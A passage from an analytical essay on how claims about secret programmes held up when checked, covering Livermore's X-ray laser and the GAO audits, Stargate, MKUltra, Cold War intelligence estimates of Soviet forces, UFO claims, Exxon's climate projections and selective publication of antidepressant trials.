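GAO had already examined the programme once. In 1985 Livermore's scientists had found that the laser pulse affected the instrument meant to measure it, which made some of the power figures unreliable. Press reports said the programme had ignored this. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), based on classified documents and interviews, described a research programme with "many unresolved issues". It found no design flaw in the instruments as such and saw no need to have delayed the most recent nuclear test. The critics named in the press were insiders or peer reviewers. Most supported the programme, and none doubted that the laser had worked as a laser.

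In its 1988 review of Teller and Wood, GAO explicitly did not try to determine who had been right, though many people expected it to. Its staff used what Livermore's managers had told officials as the standard and checked whether Teller and Wood had said anything different. They found that the managers, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of the ones he complained about.

Some of the examples count against Woodruff. Three weeks after Teller's first letter, Woodruff sent Keyworth and other officials a memo saying that two of Teller's three quantities were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, a stronger claim than Teller's. He described the third as in qualitative agreement and said that nobody could yet judge whether a weapon was feasible. His colleagues had also given dates for reaching Excalibur's brightness that were consistent with Teller's. Woodruff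 objected to Wood telling the director of the CIA in April 1985 that the laser had reached a certain energy, but Livermore's programme leader had also believed the figure until the laboratory corrected the measurements that summer.

GAO also asked selected Livermore scientists whether the disputed statements were accurate, and found no general agreement. Most of those with an opinion on the date for Super-Excalibur thought achieving it within a few years was conceivable, or at least not impossible, especially with considerable support.

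The statements described as "similar" differed considerably on Super-Excalibur. Woodruff began mentioning its brightness goal after Teller's letters, but GAO found no official statement that gave a date for reaching it. An early draft of one of Woodruff's letters to the Energy Department warned that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept", but that draft never left the laboratory. The auditors didn't search the records for statements similar to the claim about the desk-sized module because it concerned a theoretical concept. Batzel told Congress in 1986 that no data supported it. George Miller, Woodruff's successor, agreed with him that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still wasn't in 1988.

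A more basic weakness of the method was that comparing Teller with Livermore's managers would make him look reasonable if they were too optimistic as well. The Energy Department's two reviewers were no more detached, since one had run Livermore and the other had been president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had been expressing their own views. The officials who received the claims said they didn't feel misled.

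People drew opposite conclusions from the 1988 audit. The Los Angeles Times article *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* said GAO had found that some of Teller's predictions went well beyond his colleagues' assessments. Energy Secretary John Herrington said a week after the audit came out, "I put my money on Dr. Teller." The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) said GAO had concluded that Teller's letters were not unwarranted at the time, a stronger conclusion than the audit reached.

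Representative Pete Stark called the audit "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked GAO to retract it. GAO refused, replying that some of the scientists might since have changed their minds but that it had accurately reported what they said at the time. GAO defended its interviews well, but didn't answer the complaint that it had asked too narrow a question. In 1989 a House subcommittee under John Dingell looked into allegations that GAO had "whitewashed" the affair, according to The Scientist. That September the subcommittee was still investigating Woodruff's charge that his superiors had blocked his letters, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Probes Lawrence Livermore Lab* (1989).

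### What became of the laser

A test on 28 December 1985 showed that the beam was less bright than Livermore had thought, and Hecht reports that attempts to focus it also failed. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, which had access to classified material, concluded that physicists would have to confirm many of the basic concepts before anyone could evaluate the laser as a missile defence. SDI supporters attacked the report in the press, and the society's president defended it as being "as objective as humanly possible", as Goodwin reported in *Physics Today*. Underground tests continued until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and nobody built the weapon.

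The laser itself was probably real. In *X-ray lasers*, Nilsen states that Livermore made the first one in the early 1980s using a nuclear explosion. He works at Livermore, and the technical results are still classified, but he also cites a 1997 article by Soviet weapons scientists who say they did the same in 1987. They had started their programme to find out whether the laser described in the leaked *Aviation Week* article was possible.

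The Soviet figures also show roughly how far a working laser was from a weapon. The stronger device produced 100 kilojoules. Spread over a circle 100 metres wide, as in the example above, that is about a thousandth of a joule per square centimetre. Physicists estimated that destroying a missile would take about 3,000 joules per square centimetre, more than two million times as much. A weapon would have used a bigger bomb and a narrower beam, but these would have had to make up a very large difference.

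As far as anyone outside can tell, Livermore's claim that its X-ray laser existed therefore held up, but Teller's claims about its performance failed. Teller had hedged many of them with phrases such as "in principle" and "considerable luck", which Batzel cited when defending him. But Teller also wrote that Super-Excalibur seemed likely to make X-ray lasers "a really telling strategic defense technology", which they did not become.

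The overall budget was secret. GAO could say only that in fiscal year 1986 Livermore received $20 million of SDI money for the laser on top of its regular funding, and that the Pentagon proposed to transfer another $62 million to the weapons laboratories, mostly for the laser.

### Stargate

From the early 1970s, the CIA and then the US military funded research on *remote viewing*, the supposed ability to describe a distant or hidden place by psychic means. The programme went through several names, ending with Stargate, and cost about $20 million. Its supporters claimed that the ability was real and that spies could use it. In 1995 Congress told the CIA to take over the programme, and the agency first hired the nonprofit American Institutes for Research (AIR) to evaluate both claims.

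AIR reviewed the programme's laboratory research and its intelligence work separately. For the research, it recruited one expert from each side: Jessica Utts, a statistician who had worked with the programme's researchers, and Ray Hyman, a psychologist who had criticised parapsychology for decades. They concentrated on the programme's ten most recent experiments. For the intelligence work, AIR's staff interviewed the viewers, their manager and the people in other agencies who had asked for the viewers' help.

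In a typical experiment, a viewer tried to describe a hidden target picture that a computer had chosen at random. A judge then ranked five pictures, including the target, by how well they matched the description. The target should come first a fifth of the time by luck alone, or in about 20 trials out of 100. It would come first in 30 or more by luck in only about one of every 90 sets of 100 trials, and a long run of such results would rule out luck.

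Utts and Hyman agreed that the programme's results were too good to be luck. Utts concluded that psychic functioning was well established by the standards of any other science. The effects were about as large as those other laboratories had reported, and she thought it unlikely that the same hidden flaw had affected all of them. She advised researchers to study how the ability worked instead of trying to prove that it existed.

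Hyman replied that ruling out luck doesn't establish the cause. In most of the experiments, the judge was the head of the research project, who knew the viewers and their habits, and nobody had shown that independent judges would get the same results. He also noted that parapsychologists define their effect negatively, as whatever remains once they exclude every ordinary explanation, so an unnoticed error looks exactly like a psychic power. Secrecy made this worse by keeping most of the work from the critics best placed to find errors.

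Hyman's reading is safer, because mistakes in judging are common and would be enough to explain the results. But two well-qualified people read the same reports and disagreed, so access to the secret experiments didn't settle the matter. Settling it would have taken new experiments with independent judges.

AIR reached a much clearer conclusion about spying, finding no case in which remote viewing had guided an intelligence operation. The descriptions were vague, and users had to decide for themselves which parts to believe. AIR suspected that in some of the famous successes, the viewers had known more about the target beforehand than the stories suggested. Even if Utts was right, picking the correct picture out of five slightly more often than chance would not help an analyst much, because an analyst has no list of five to choose from.

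Edwin May, who had directed the research, complained that AIR had looked at only a small part of the work. That is fair regarding the earlier operations, but after more than 20 years, the programme's recent customers couldn't name a decision it had influenced. The CIA closed the programme in 1995.

### The nuclear aircraft and MKUltra

In 1946 the US Army Air Forces began work on a bomber that would use a reactor instead of fuel to heat the air in its jet engines, so it could stay up for days. Two years later a panel at MIT judged such an aircraft possible but said it would take about fifteen years and cost at least a billion dollars. Supporters kept promising an early flight, and in the late 1950s reports that the Soviet Union already had a nuclear-powered bomber helped their case. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat on the ground, and flew a working reactor in a converted bomber to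 test the shielding, though it didn't power the plane. They never solved the problem that a reactor with enough shielding to protect the crew was extremely heavy.

President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961, after fifteen years and about a billion dollars, when a useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. GAO, which had access to Air Force and Atomic Energy Commission records, reviewed the project in 1963 and put much of the blame on repeated changes of direction. The MIT panel had been roughly right about the time and money needed to find out that the idea wasn't practical.

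In 1953 the CIA began MKUltra, a search for drugs and other techniques that could control behaviour or make prisoners talk. It cost about $10 million and paid for 149 subprojects, some of which gave LSD to people without their knowledge. The CIA's inspector general reviewed it in 1963 and objected so strongly to the secret testing that the agency suspended it. According to an internal assessment, the CIA still had no effective truth serum or knockout pill as of 1960.

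Senate investigators reached much the same view of MKUltra in the 1970s, but with far less evidence. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, had ordered the project's files destroyed in 1973, and most of the surviving records were financial papers stored elsewhere. The investigators could therefore establish what the agency had paid for more easily than what the experiments had found. If the CIA had found a working truth serum, it would probably have kept using it, though someone could still argue that the lost files contained a success.

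### Secret projects that worked

Some secret projects did what their managers had promised. On 30 December 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, told the army's chief of staff that the first uranium bomb should be ready around 1 August 1945 and explode with the force of about 10,000 tons of TNT. The army dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August, and it yielded about 15,000 tons. Groves was less confident about the plutonium bomb and expected the first ones to yield only about 500 tons, but the one tested in New Mexico in July 1945 yielded more than 20,000 tons.

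The CORONA satellites photographed the Soviet Union from orbit and dropped the film by parachute for an aircraft to catch. President Eisenhower approved the project in early 1958. After a dozen failed missions, a flight in August 1960 brought back pictures of more Soviet territory than all earlier spy-plane missions combined. The government declassified CORONA in 1995 and released more than 800,000 photographs, so anyone can now check what the cameras could see.

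Lockheed's engineers claimed in the mid-1970s that an aircraft made of flat, angled panels would be almost invisible to radar. They tested a model on a pole in 1976 and flew a small prototype the next year. The resulting aircraft, the F-117, flew nearly 1,300 missions in the 1991 Gulf War without a loss. The Pentagon said about 80% of the F-117's bombs hit their targets, but GAO checked the records in 1997 and put the figure between 41% and 60%.

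| Project | Approximate cost | First test of the complete system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | $2 billion | 1945, three years after the army took charge | held up |
| CORONA | $850 million | 1960, two and a half years after approval | held up |
| F-117 | more than $6 billion | 1981, after a prototype in 1977 | held up on radar, in part on bombing |
| X-ray laser weapon | secret | never | failed |
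| Nuclear aircraft | $1 billion | never | failed |
| Stargate | $20 million | repeated use, but no clear measure of success | failed as a spying tool |
| MKUltra | $10 million | repeated trials, but no clear measure of success | failed |

### Why some worked and others didn't

The projects that succeeded mostly relied on physics that people already understood. Scientists had published the discovery of nuclear fission before the war, and Lockheed based its calculations on a Soviet physicist's published work on how edges scatter radio waves. CORONA needed better rockets and film but no new science. Stargate, by contrast, had no theory of how remote viewing could work. The X-ray laser is harder to place because its supporters understood how to make a laser but not how to make it bright enough. The nuclear aircraft failed despite sound physics because its reactor worked but was too heavy.

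Early testing seems to matter more, if the test covers the whole job and has an obvious result. CORONA's managers had little room to dispute whether a capsule contained film. Teller could point to successful laser tests, and the Air Force to engines running on reactor heat, but these didn't show that anyone could build either weapon. The people running Stargate and MKUltra conducted many trials, but they had considerable freedom to decide what counted as a success.

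Internal criticism helped when managers acted on it. In 1944 measurements at Los Alamos showed that plutonium from reactors would set off a simple gun-type bomb too early. The laboratory abandoned that design within weeks and reorganised around a different one. Woodruff was a senior critic at Livermore, but his director stopped him from issuing written corrections. The nuclear aircraft project continued for thirteen years after the MIT panel's warning in 1948.

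The navy's A-12, another stealth aircraft, suggests that bad reporting can make claims about a secret project unreliable even when the physics is familiar. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the project was on track. Within weeks the contractors admitted that it was badly late and over budget, and a navy inquiry later found that managers had discounted an analyst's forecast of the overrun. Cheney cancelled the A-12 in January 1991, after the government had spent billions of dollars without getting an aircraft.

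Seven famous projects and one cancelled aircraft are too few to prove a rule, and a fatal flaw is easy to spot once a project has failed. Outside review doesn't explain why some projects worked and others failed. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee was examining waste in war spending, agreed not to investigate the atomic bomb project, and the bomb still worked.

Outsiders can sometimes learn whether anyone has tested a complete system, but they are much less likely to learn how managers treat internal critics. Woodruff's grievance reached the press two years after he resigned, and only because someone anonymously mailed a copy to a group of scientists, most of whom opposed SDI.

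## Outsiders' claims about hidden programmes, checked by inspections and archives

While Livermore was overselling its X-ray laser, the Pentagon was telling the public that the Soviet Union already had lasers that could damage American satellites. Nobody at the Pentagon had been inside the buildings said to house those lasers. Teller had his own test data, even if he read too much into them, whereas outsiders usually have to work from satellite photographs, intercepted signals and whatever the other side lets them see.

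Their mistakes therefore have different causes. One is worst-case reasoning. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, explains that American analysts considered it prudent, since underestimating a threat could mean defeat while overestimating it would only mean spending too much on defence. Another is budgets, because for most of the 1950s the CIA relied on the armed services for figures on Soviet forces, and a service could ask for more money if its Soviet counterpart looked strong. The other side may also be lying, which can lead to overestimates or underestimates because governments pretend to have some weapons and hide others.

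### Bombers and missiles

At an air display in 1955, the Soviet air force flew ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand, apparently more than once and in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. Since some of any air force's planes are always out of service, analysts reasoned that the total could be as high as 40. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the ten were probably all the Bisons that existed.

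American estimates from 1955 to 1957 projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers. The Soviet Union never had more than 150, plus 50 fitted out as tankers. Most of this error came from an assumption about what Soviet leaders wanted, not from the trick at the air display. The leaders had little interest in heavy bombers and soon decided to concentrate on missiles, but analysts assumed in a March 1956 estimate that they would put substantial effort into long-range bombers because they would need them to attack American nuclear forces. American U-2 spy planes photographed nine bomber bases in July 1956, and the photographs showed no Bisons at any of them, as the C&E Museum's *Metz, France* recounts. By 1958 the "bomber gap" had disappeared.

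Fear of a "missile gap" replaced the earlier fear of a "bomber gap". Until early 1957, analysts expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) to be ready in 1960 or 1961, which was about right. The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. That December, a hurried new estimate forecast 100 ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had only four in 1961.

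Soviet boasts, the interests of the US armed services and differing interpretations of the same facts all contributed to errors in US estimates of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. According to a CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the agency's analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. In 1960 the US Air Force, which stood to gain most from a Soviet missile threat, predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 200 ICBMs by the following summer, while the army and navy predicted about 50. When the Soviet Union stopped testing its ICBM for a long stretch in 1958 and 1959, the air force concluded that the missile worked and was already going into service, while the CIA, army and navy correctly suspected that it had problems.

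The matter took a long time to settle because analysts needed photographs of every plausible missile site to show that the Soviet Union had hardly any missiles. The CORONA satellites supplied these in 1961. In the same year, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev had been bluffing. That September, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961, reproduced by the Office of the Historian) put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 10 to 25 and described itself as being on "firmer ground than any previous estimate".

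Worst-case reasoning might suggest that outsiders nearly always guess too high, but Garthoff's figures show large errors in both directions:

| Soviet forces | American estimate | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 700–800 (made in 1955–57) | at most 150, plus 50 tankers |
| ICBMs in mid-1961 | up to 500 (1957) | 4 |
| Soldiers, sailors and airmen | 4.3 million (1958) | about 3.6 million |
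| Medium-range bombers | about 700 by 1958 (1954–57) | more than 1,400 by 1960 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missile launchers | 250 (1960) | 709 |
| ICBMs in mid-1970 | 400–700 (1964) | 1,371 |

The low estimates for medium-range weapons came from what intelligence officers call mirror-imaging. American planners cared most about weapons that could reach the United States, and they assumed that Soviet planners did too. But Soviet planners had American and allied forces close to their borders, so they wanted plenty of weapons that could reach Europe and Asia. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence, estimated ICBMs better than the Americans did but also did poorly on shorter-range missiles. The evidence was so thin that the estimates depended mainly on the analysts' assumptions.

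In January 1960 Khrushchev said that he had 3,624,000 people under arms. The CIA asked the American services to justify their higher figure in detail, and in many cases they couldn't. A new estimate found that Khrushchev's number was "substantially correct", even though he had lied about his missiles a year earlier.

The forecasts of ICBM numbers in the 1960s were too low partly because analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would stop once it had enough missiles to deter an attack. In reaction to these errors, the Ford administration let a group of outside experts, known as Team B, write a competing assessment in 1976. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits Team B with exposing mirror-imaging and other bad habits at the CIA. Team B was right about those habits, but its own forecasts were too high. It suggested that the Soviet Union might build 500 Backfire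 bombers by early 1984, and the actual number was about 235.

### A nuclear bomber and a beam weapon

On 1 December 1958 *Aviation Week* reported that the Soviet Union was flight-testing a nuclear-powered bomber, and that many foreigners had seen it near Moscow. The report helped keep the American nuclear aircraft project going, although President Eisenhower said there was no reliable evidence for it. The plane seems to have been the M-50, which had ordinary jet engines and did not fly until October 1959. The Soviet Union did put a reactor in a bomber in 1961, but only to test the shielding, as the Americans had done.

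Aviation Week (May 1977) reported that the Soviet Union might soon have a beam weapon "capable of neutralizing the entire United States ballistic missile force". The weapon would supposedly fire a stream of charged particles at incoming warheads. The main source was Major General George Keegan, who had just retired as head of air force intelligence, and the main evidence was a guarded site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan.

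American visitors toured the site in September 1992. It had been a test centre for nuclear rockets, in which a reactor heats hydrogen and blasts it out of the back. Pike (1992), in *The Death-Beam Gap*, goes through Keegan's clues and finds an explanation for each:

| Clue | Keegan's camp's interpretation | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| a building 700 feet long | a particle accelerator and its power supply | a hall for testing three reactors |
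| steel spheres 18 metres wide, set in granite | stores for the energy of nuclear explosions | tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| tank cars full of liquid hydrogen | coolant for pumping out the beam tubes | rocket propellant |
| rings of sensors around the site | instruments for tracking the beam | radiation monitors |
| large hydrogen flames | tests of the beam | tests of the reactors |

Every clue was a real observation, and none was absurd as evidence for a beam weapon, but the case needed all of the interpretations to be right. Daniel Graham, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency who took a hard line on the Soviet Union, objected that a single worst-case assumption could turn out to be correct, but that a conclusion resting on a string of them "never is". If five independent assumptions each have a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 17%.

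Most of the government agreed with Graham. President Carter, his defence secretary and the CIA all rejected the claim within weeks, as did Bobby Inman, then acting head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, who said there was "no basis in available evidence" for it. An outsider who asked whether the experts with access agreed with one another would have got the right answer fifteen years before the visit.

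Pike found no sign that anyone had proposed a nuclear rocket at the time. The United States had already abandoned its own, and the Soviet Union had not announced that it had one. Soviet managers also scheduled reactor tests for times when American photographic satellites weren't overhead. Their secrecy probably made a harmless project look threatening. Pike was a critic of missile defence, but he relied on a visitor's trip report, and he acknowledged unresolved questions. Some of the tests that American sensors had supposedly detected don't match the Soviet dates, and scientists at Semipalatinsk did use a reactor to test ideas for lasers.

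The claim had consequences even though most officials rejected it. Pike argues that the controversy helped expand American work on beam weapons, which later formed the basis of the Strategic Defense Initiative. The claim also reportedly misled some young Russian scientists, who were thrilled to be posted to Semipalatinsk in the 1980s because they expected to work on "Keegan's beam", and were disappointed to learn that it didn't exist.

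### The lasers at Sary Shagan

The next claim came from the US government itself, which estimated in early 1978 that the Soviet Union had a ground-based laser that could destroy sensors on satellites up to 800 kilometres high, according to The Space Review's *Lazy Cat on a mountaintop*. The CIA's *Soviet Directed Energy Weapons* (1985) stated without qualification that such a laser existed. The Department of Defense's *Strategic Defense and Space Operations* (1987) was a little more cautious, saying that the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan had two lasers that were "probably capable of damaging some components of satellites in orbit".

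In July 1989 a group of ten Americans, including physicists and members of Congress, visited the site. *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym* (Cochran, Paine and von Hippel, 1989) describes two laser systems, combined into one beam for measuring the distance to targets, and a computer that took punched cards. The first laser system consisted of 19 ruby lasers averaging 5 watts each, or about 95 watts in all. The second, a carbon dioxide laser, produced 20 kilowatts, but only 1 or 2 kilowatts got through the optics.

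These figures allow a rough check of the Pentagon's claim. The carbon dioxide beam was less than 30 centimetres wide when it left the building, and a beam that narrow spreads out because light is a wave. Even with perfect optics, it would deliver an average of about 8 watts per square metre to a satellite 400 kilometres up, compared with about 1,360 from sunlight. A satellite's camera is more delicate than the rest because it gathers and focuses light, and the Pentagon had spoken only of "components". But the operators had failed to track a satellite continuously, even one with a reflector to help them. The visitors concluded that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to do damage.

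A Pentagon spokesman said, "There is no change in our estimate," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, said the visitors had been duped and had seen only part of a much larger complex. The same article notes that the Pentagon was asking for $94.5 million for similar American weapons that year, citing the Soviet threat as a reason.

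Gaffney's objection was reasonable in principle, because a tour covers only what the hosts choose to show. The visitors did see a huge, empty underground room that their hosts said they had built around 1970 for a high-powered laser and then abandoned. But Soviet papers released later support the visitors. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, found that the Soviet Union had several laser-weapon programmes. One, begun in 1976 to put an anti-satellite laser in orbit, had produced no hardware by 1984. A Soviet commission set up after Reagan's 1983 speech thought it unlikely that anyone would deploy even prototypes of beam weapons before about 2000. In 1987, the Pentagon said the Soviet Union could have a prototype in space by the end of the decade.

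The Pentagon was therefore right that the Soviet Union was working on laser weapons, but wrong that it had one at Sary Shagan capable of damaging satellites. It was more accurate about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet Union said was for tracking objects in space. American officials said the radar was for spotting missiles and broke a 1972 treaty, and in October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* reports that the American visitors agreed about the violation, but thought the radar was suitable only for early warning and couldn't direct a missile defence. A satellite photograph shows which way a radar faces, which is good evidence of its purpose, but it doesn't show how strong a laser is.

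### Biopreparat and Iraq

Satellite photographs are even less useful for finding biological weapons, because a factory that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to do civilian medical research. This cover gave the institutes an excuse for buying equipment and dealing with foreign scientists. Tens of thousands of people worked for the secret programme, and many junior staff knew only their own part of the work.

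The West's one strong clue was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in April 1979 in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the laboratory, but some respected outside scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. Meselson later led a team to Sverdlovsk that mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day, which contaminated meat could not explain. By then President Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

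Even the officials who suspected a secret programme had no idea how big it was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He described a large network working on plague and other diseases. British and American inspectors visited four sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some rooms, but the inspectors saw production and testing equipment that made little sense for vaccine research. Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. In 1995 American officials gained access to a plant at Stepnogorsk, in newly independent Kazakhstan, which could have made some 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year of war. The plant was physical evidence that did not depend on the word of the two defectors, who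 might have exaggerated. The Americans had been right to suspect a secret programme, but the usual estimates of its size had been far too low.

In 2002, by contrast, American intelligence overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. An estimate that October judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country, interviewed officials and read captured documents. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had destroyed its undeclared stocks of chemical weapons that same year. It found only a small number of old munitions. Saddam Hussein had hoped to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and had kept some doubt alive partly to deter Iran. The analysts also wanted to avoid repeating an earlier mistake. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors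 had found an Iraqi nuclear programme much more advanced than American intelligence had believed.

### Scoring the estimates

These cases are famous largely because the errors were big. Ordinary estimates seem to have a better record, at least for nuclear weapons. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct. The assessments were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s and highly accurate in the 1960s, which the study attributes to learning from early failures. The overall figure may slightly overstate the analysts' skill, since most countries never seek nuclear weapons, so always answering "no" would often be right.

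It also matters whether a claim is testable. According to an article in the CIA's journal, an analyst who calls something "possible" has said only that it can't be ruled out. Almost no outcome could prove such a statement wrong. "Probable" means a chance of about 60 or 65%, so more than a third of such predictions would fail even if the analyst judged the odds correctly.

Research described in Good Authority, a political science publication, found that since the 1960s intelligence agencies have underestimated other countries' nuclear progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it. Iraq in 2003, whose progress they overestimated, was a major exception. The overall pattern is surprising because the bomber gap, the missile gap and Iraq have given outsiders' claims a reputation for exaggeration.

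### Claims about alien technology

Some outsiders make claims about their own government. In July 2023 David Grusch, a former air force intelligence officer, told Congress that the United States had long run a secret programme to reverse-engineer recovered UFOs. He had not worked on such a programme and said others had told him about it.

The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) published a historical review of claims about hidden alien technology in March 2024. NPR's *Pentagon finds 'no evidence' of alien technology in new UFO report* (2024) reports that AARO found no verifiable evidence that the government or private companies had ever had such technology. When AARO followed up one witness's story that a former officer had touched an alien spacecraft, the officer denied it on the record. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *U.S. Has 'No Evidence' of Alien Technology, New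 Pentagon Report Finds*, AARO concluded that the alleged programmes didn't exist, were real secret programmes unrelated to aliens, or led back to a programme that had been shut down. Universe Today's *Pentagon Report Rules Out UFO Cover-Up, But the Debate Goes On* notes that a small number of sightings remain unexplained.

AARO is part of the department accused of the cover-up, so believers have some reason to distrust it. Like the missile analysts in 1961, it also couldn't search everywhere. But a single object could prove Grusch's claim, and none has appeared.

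Real secret projects account for some UFO stories. In 1947 a rancher near Roswell, New Mexico, found wreckage that probably came from Project Mogul, which used strings of balloons to listen for Soviet nuclear tests. The military said it was a weather balloon. From the mid-1950s the U-2 flew at over 60,000 feet, far higher than most people thought a plane could go. At dusk its silver wings caught the sun after the sky below had gone dark, and airline pilots reported fiery objects high above them. Air force investigators could match some of these reports to U-2 flights but weren't allowed to tell the witnesses.

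Officials have sometimes encouraged the confusion. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that in the 1980s an air force colonel had given faked photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, the Nevada base where the air force was testing stealth aircraft. The newspaper also described a decades-long hazing ritual in which commanders new to some of the most secret air force programmes received a picture of a supposed anti-gravity craft and orders never to mention it again. Many never learned it was a joke, and the Pentagon ordered the practice to stop only in 2023. A witness who says senior insiders told him about alien technology may therefore be accurately repeating what those insiders believed.

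## Company research opened by courts, leaks and regulators

Companies keep research secret too, and some have told the public the opposite of what their own scientists had found. Courts, journalists and regulators have opened enough company files for researchers to check hidden results against measurements, such as the Earth's temperature.

### Exxon's warming forecasts

In 2015 journalists uncovered memos showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon had been warning managers about global warming since the late 1970s. Executives had meanwhile cast doubt on global warming. In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections came from "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation".

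*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) checked how good the company's own projections were. The researchers searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications, and found temperature projections in seven internal memos (1977 to 1985) and five papers (1985 to 2003). These twelve documents contained 16 projections, because some gave separate figures for high and low emissions.

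For each projection, they compared the predicted warming per decade with thermometer records up to 2019. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Suppose a scientist predicted 0.20°C per decade and the actual figure was 0.18°C. If the uncertainty in the difference is 0.04°C either way, the interval runs from −0.02°C to 0.06°C and the projection passes. If the uncertainty is only 0.01°C, the interval runs from 0.01°C to 0.03°C and the same projection fails.

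By this test, 10 of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate, or 10 of 12 (83%) when each graph or table is counted once. Supran and colleagues also compared warming with the extra heat trapped by greenhouse gases, so that a wrong guess about future emissions wouldn't count against a projection. By that test, 12 of the 16 projections and 9 of the 12 graphs and tables were accurate, both 75%.

This test favours vague forecasts, since a wide uncertainty range makes it easier to pass. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a *skill score*, which compares a projection's errors with those of a forecast of no warming. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no better than predicting no change scores zero. The company's projections averaged 67%, compared with 69% for 18 academic and government projections from the same period. The company's scientists typically estimated that human-caused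 warming would become detectable around 2000. The UN's climate panel announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it.

In *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be* (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023), Exxon spokesman Todd Spitler said the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists. He said critics were presenting "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign, and pointed to more than 150 papers from the company's climate research. Exxon also won a 2019 case in New York, as *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes, though that case concerned what it had told investors. Scientific American's *Exxon's Own Models Predicted Global Warming* reports that Oreskes did 3.5 hours of paid consulting in 2017 for a law firm that represents opponents of the oil companies. The consulting is relevant, but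 anyone can compare Exxon's graphs with the temperature record, and several climate scientists did so on Twitter before the study came out.

Spitler has a point about the papers. The highest-scoring projection, at 99%, was published openly in 1985. Even the memos contained little research that was Exxon's alone. Of their eight projections, three came from outside scientists and four from a model that Exxon had developed with an academic. Exxon seems to have produced only one by itself, in a 1982 briefing marked "proprietary". That projection scored 82% but narrowly failed the accuracy test.

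The eight projections in the memos scored about 60% on average, compared with 74% for the eight published ones. Most of this gap comes from one early projection, borrowed from outside the company, that predicted far too much warming. Without it, the memos average 71%. Exxon's hidden forecasts were about as good as the published ones, probably because the same scientists worked closely with outside researchers.

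The tobacco companies' hidden findings on nicotine were also right. In 1963 the general counsel of Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In the early 1980s, scientists at Philip Morris found that rats repeatedly pressed a lever to get nicotine. The company made them withdraw a paper about it and closed their laboratory in 1984. In 1988 the US Surgeon General concluded from open research that nicotine was addictive, but in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they didn't believe it. Leaks and lawsuits then brought out the internal documents, and in 1998 the industry agreed to a settlement that Scientific American puts at $206 billion. Nobody has scored the nicotine research as a whole the way Supran and colleagues scored Exxon's forecasts.

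### Antidepressant trials

Drug trials provide better evidence because the regulator has a complete list of them. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to register its trials with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and say in advance how it will measure success. It must then submit all the results, including the raw data, whether or not it publishes them.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials with the medical literature. The trials covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

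| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

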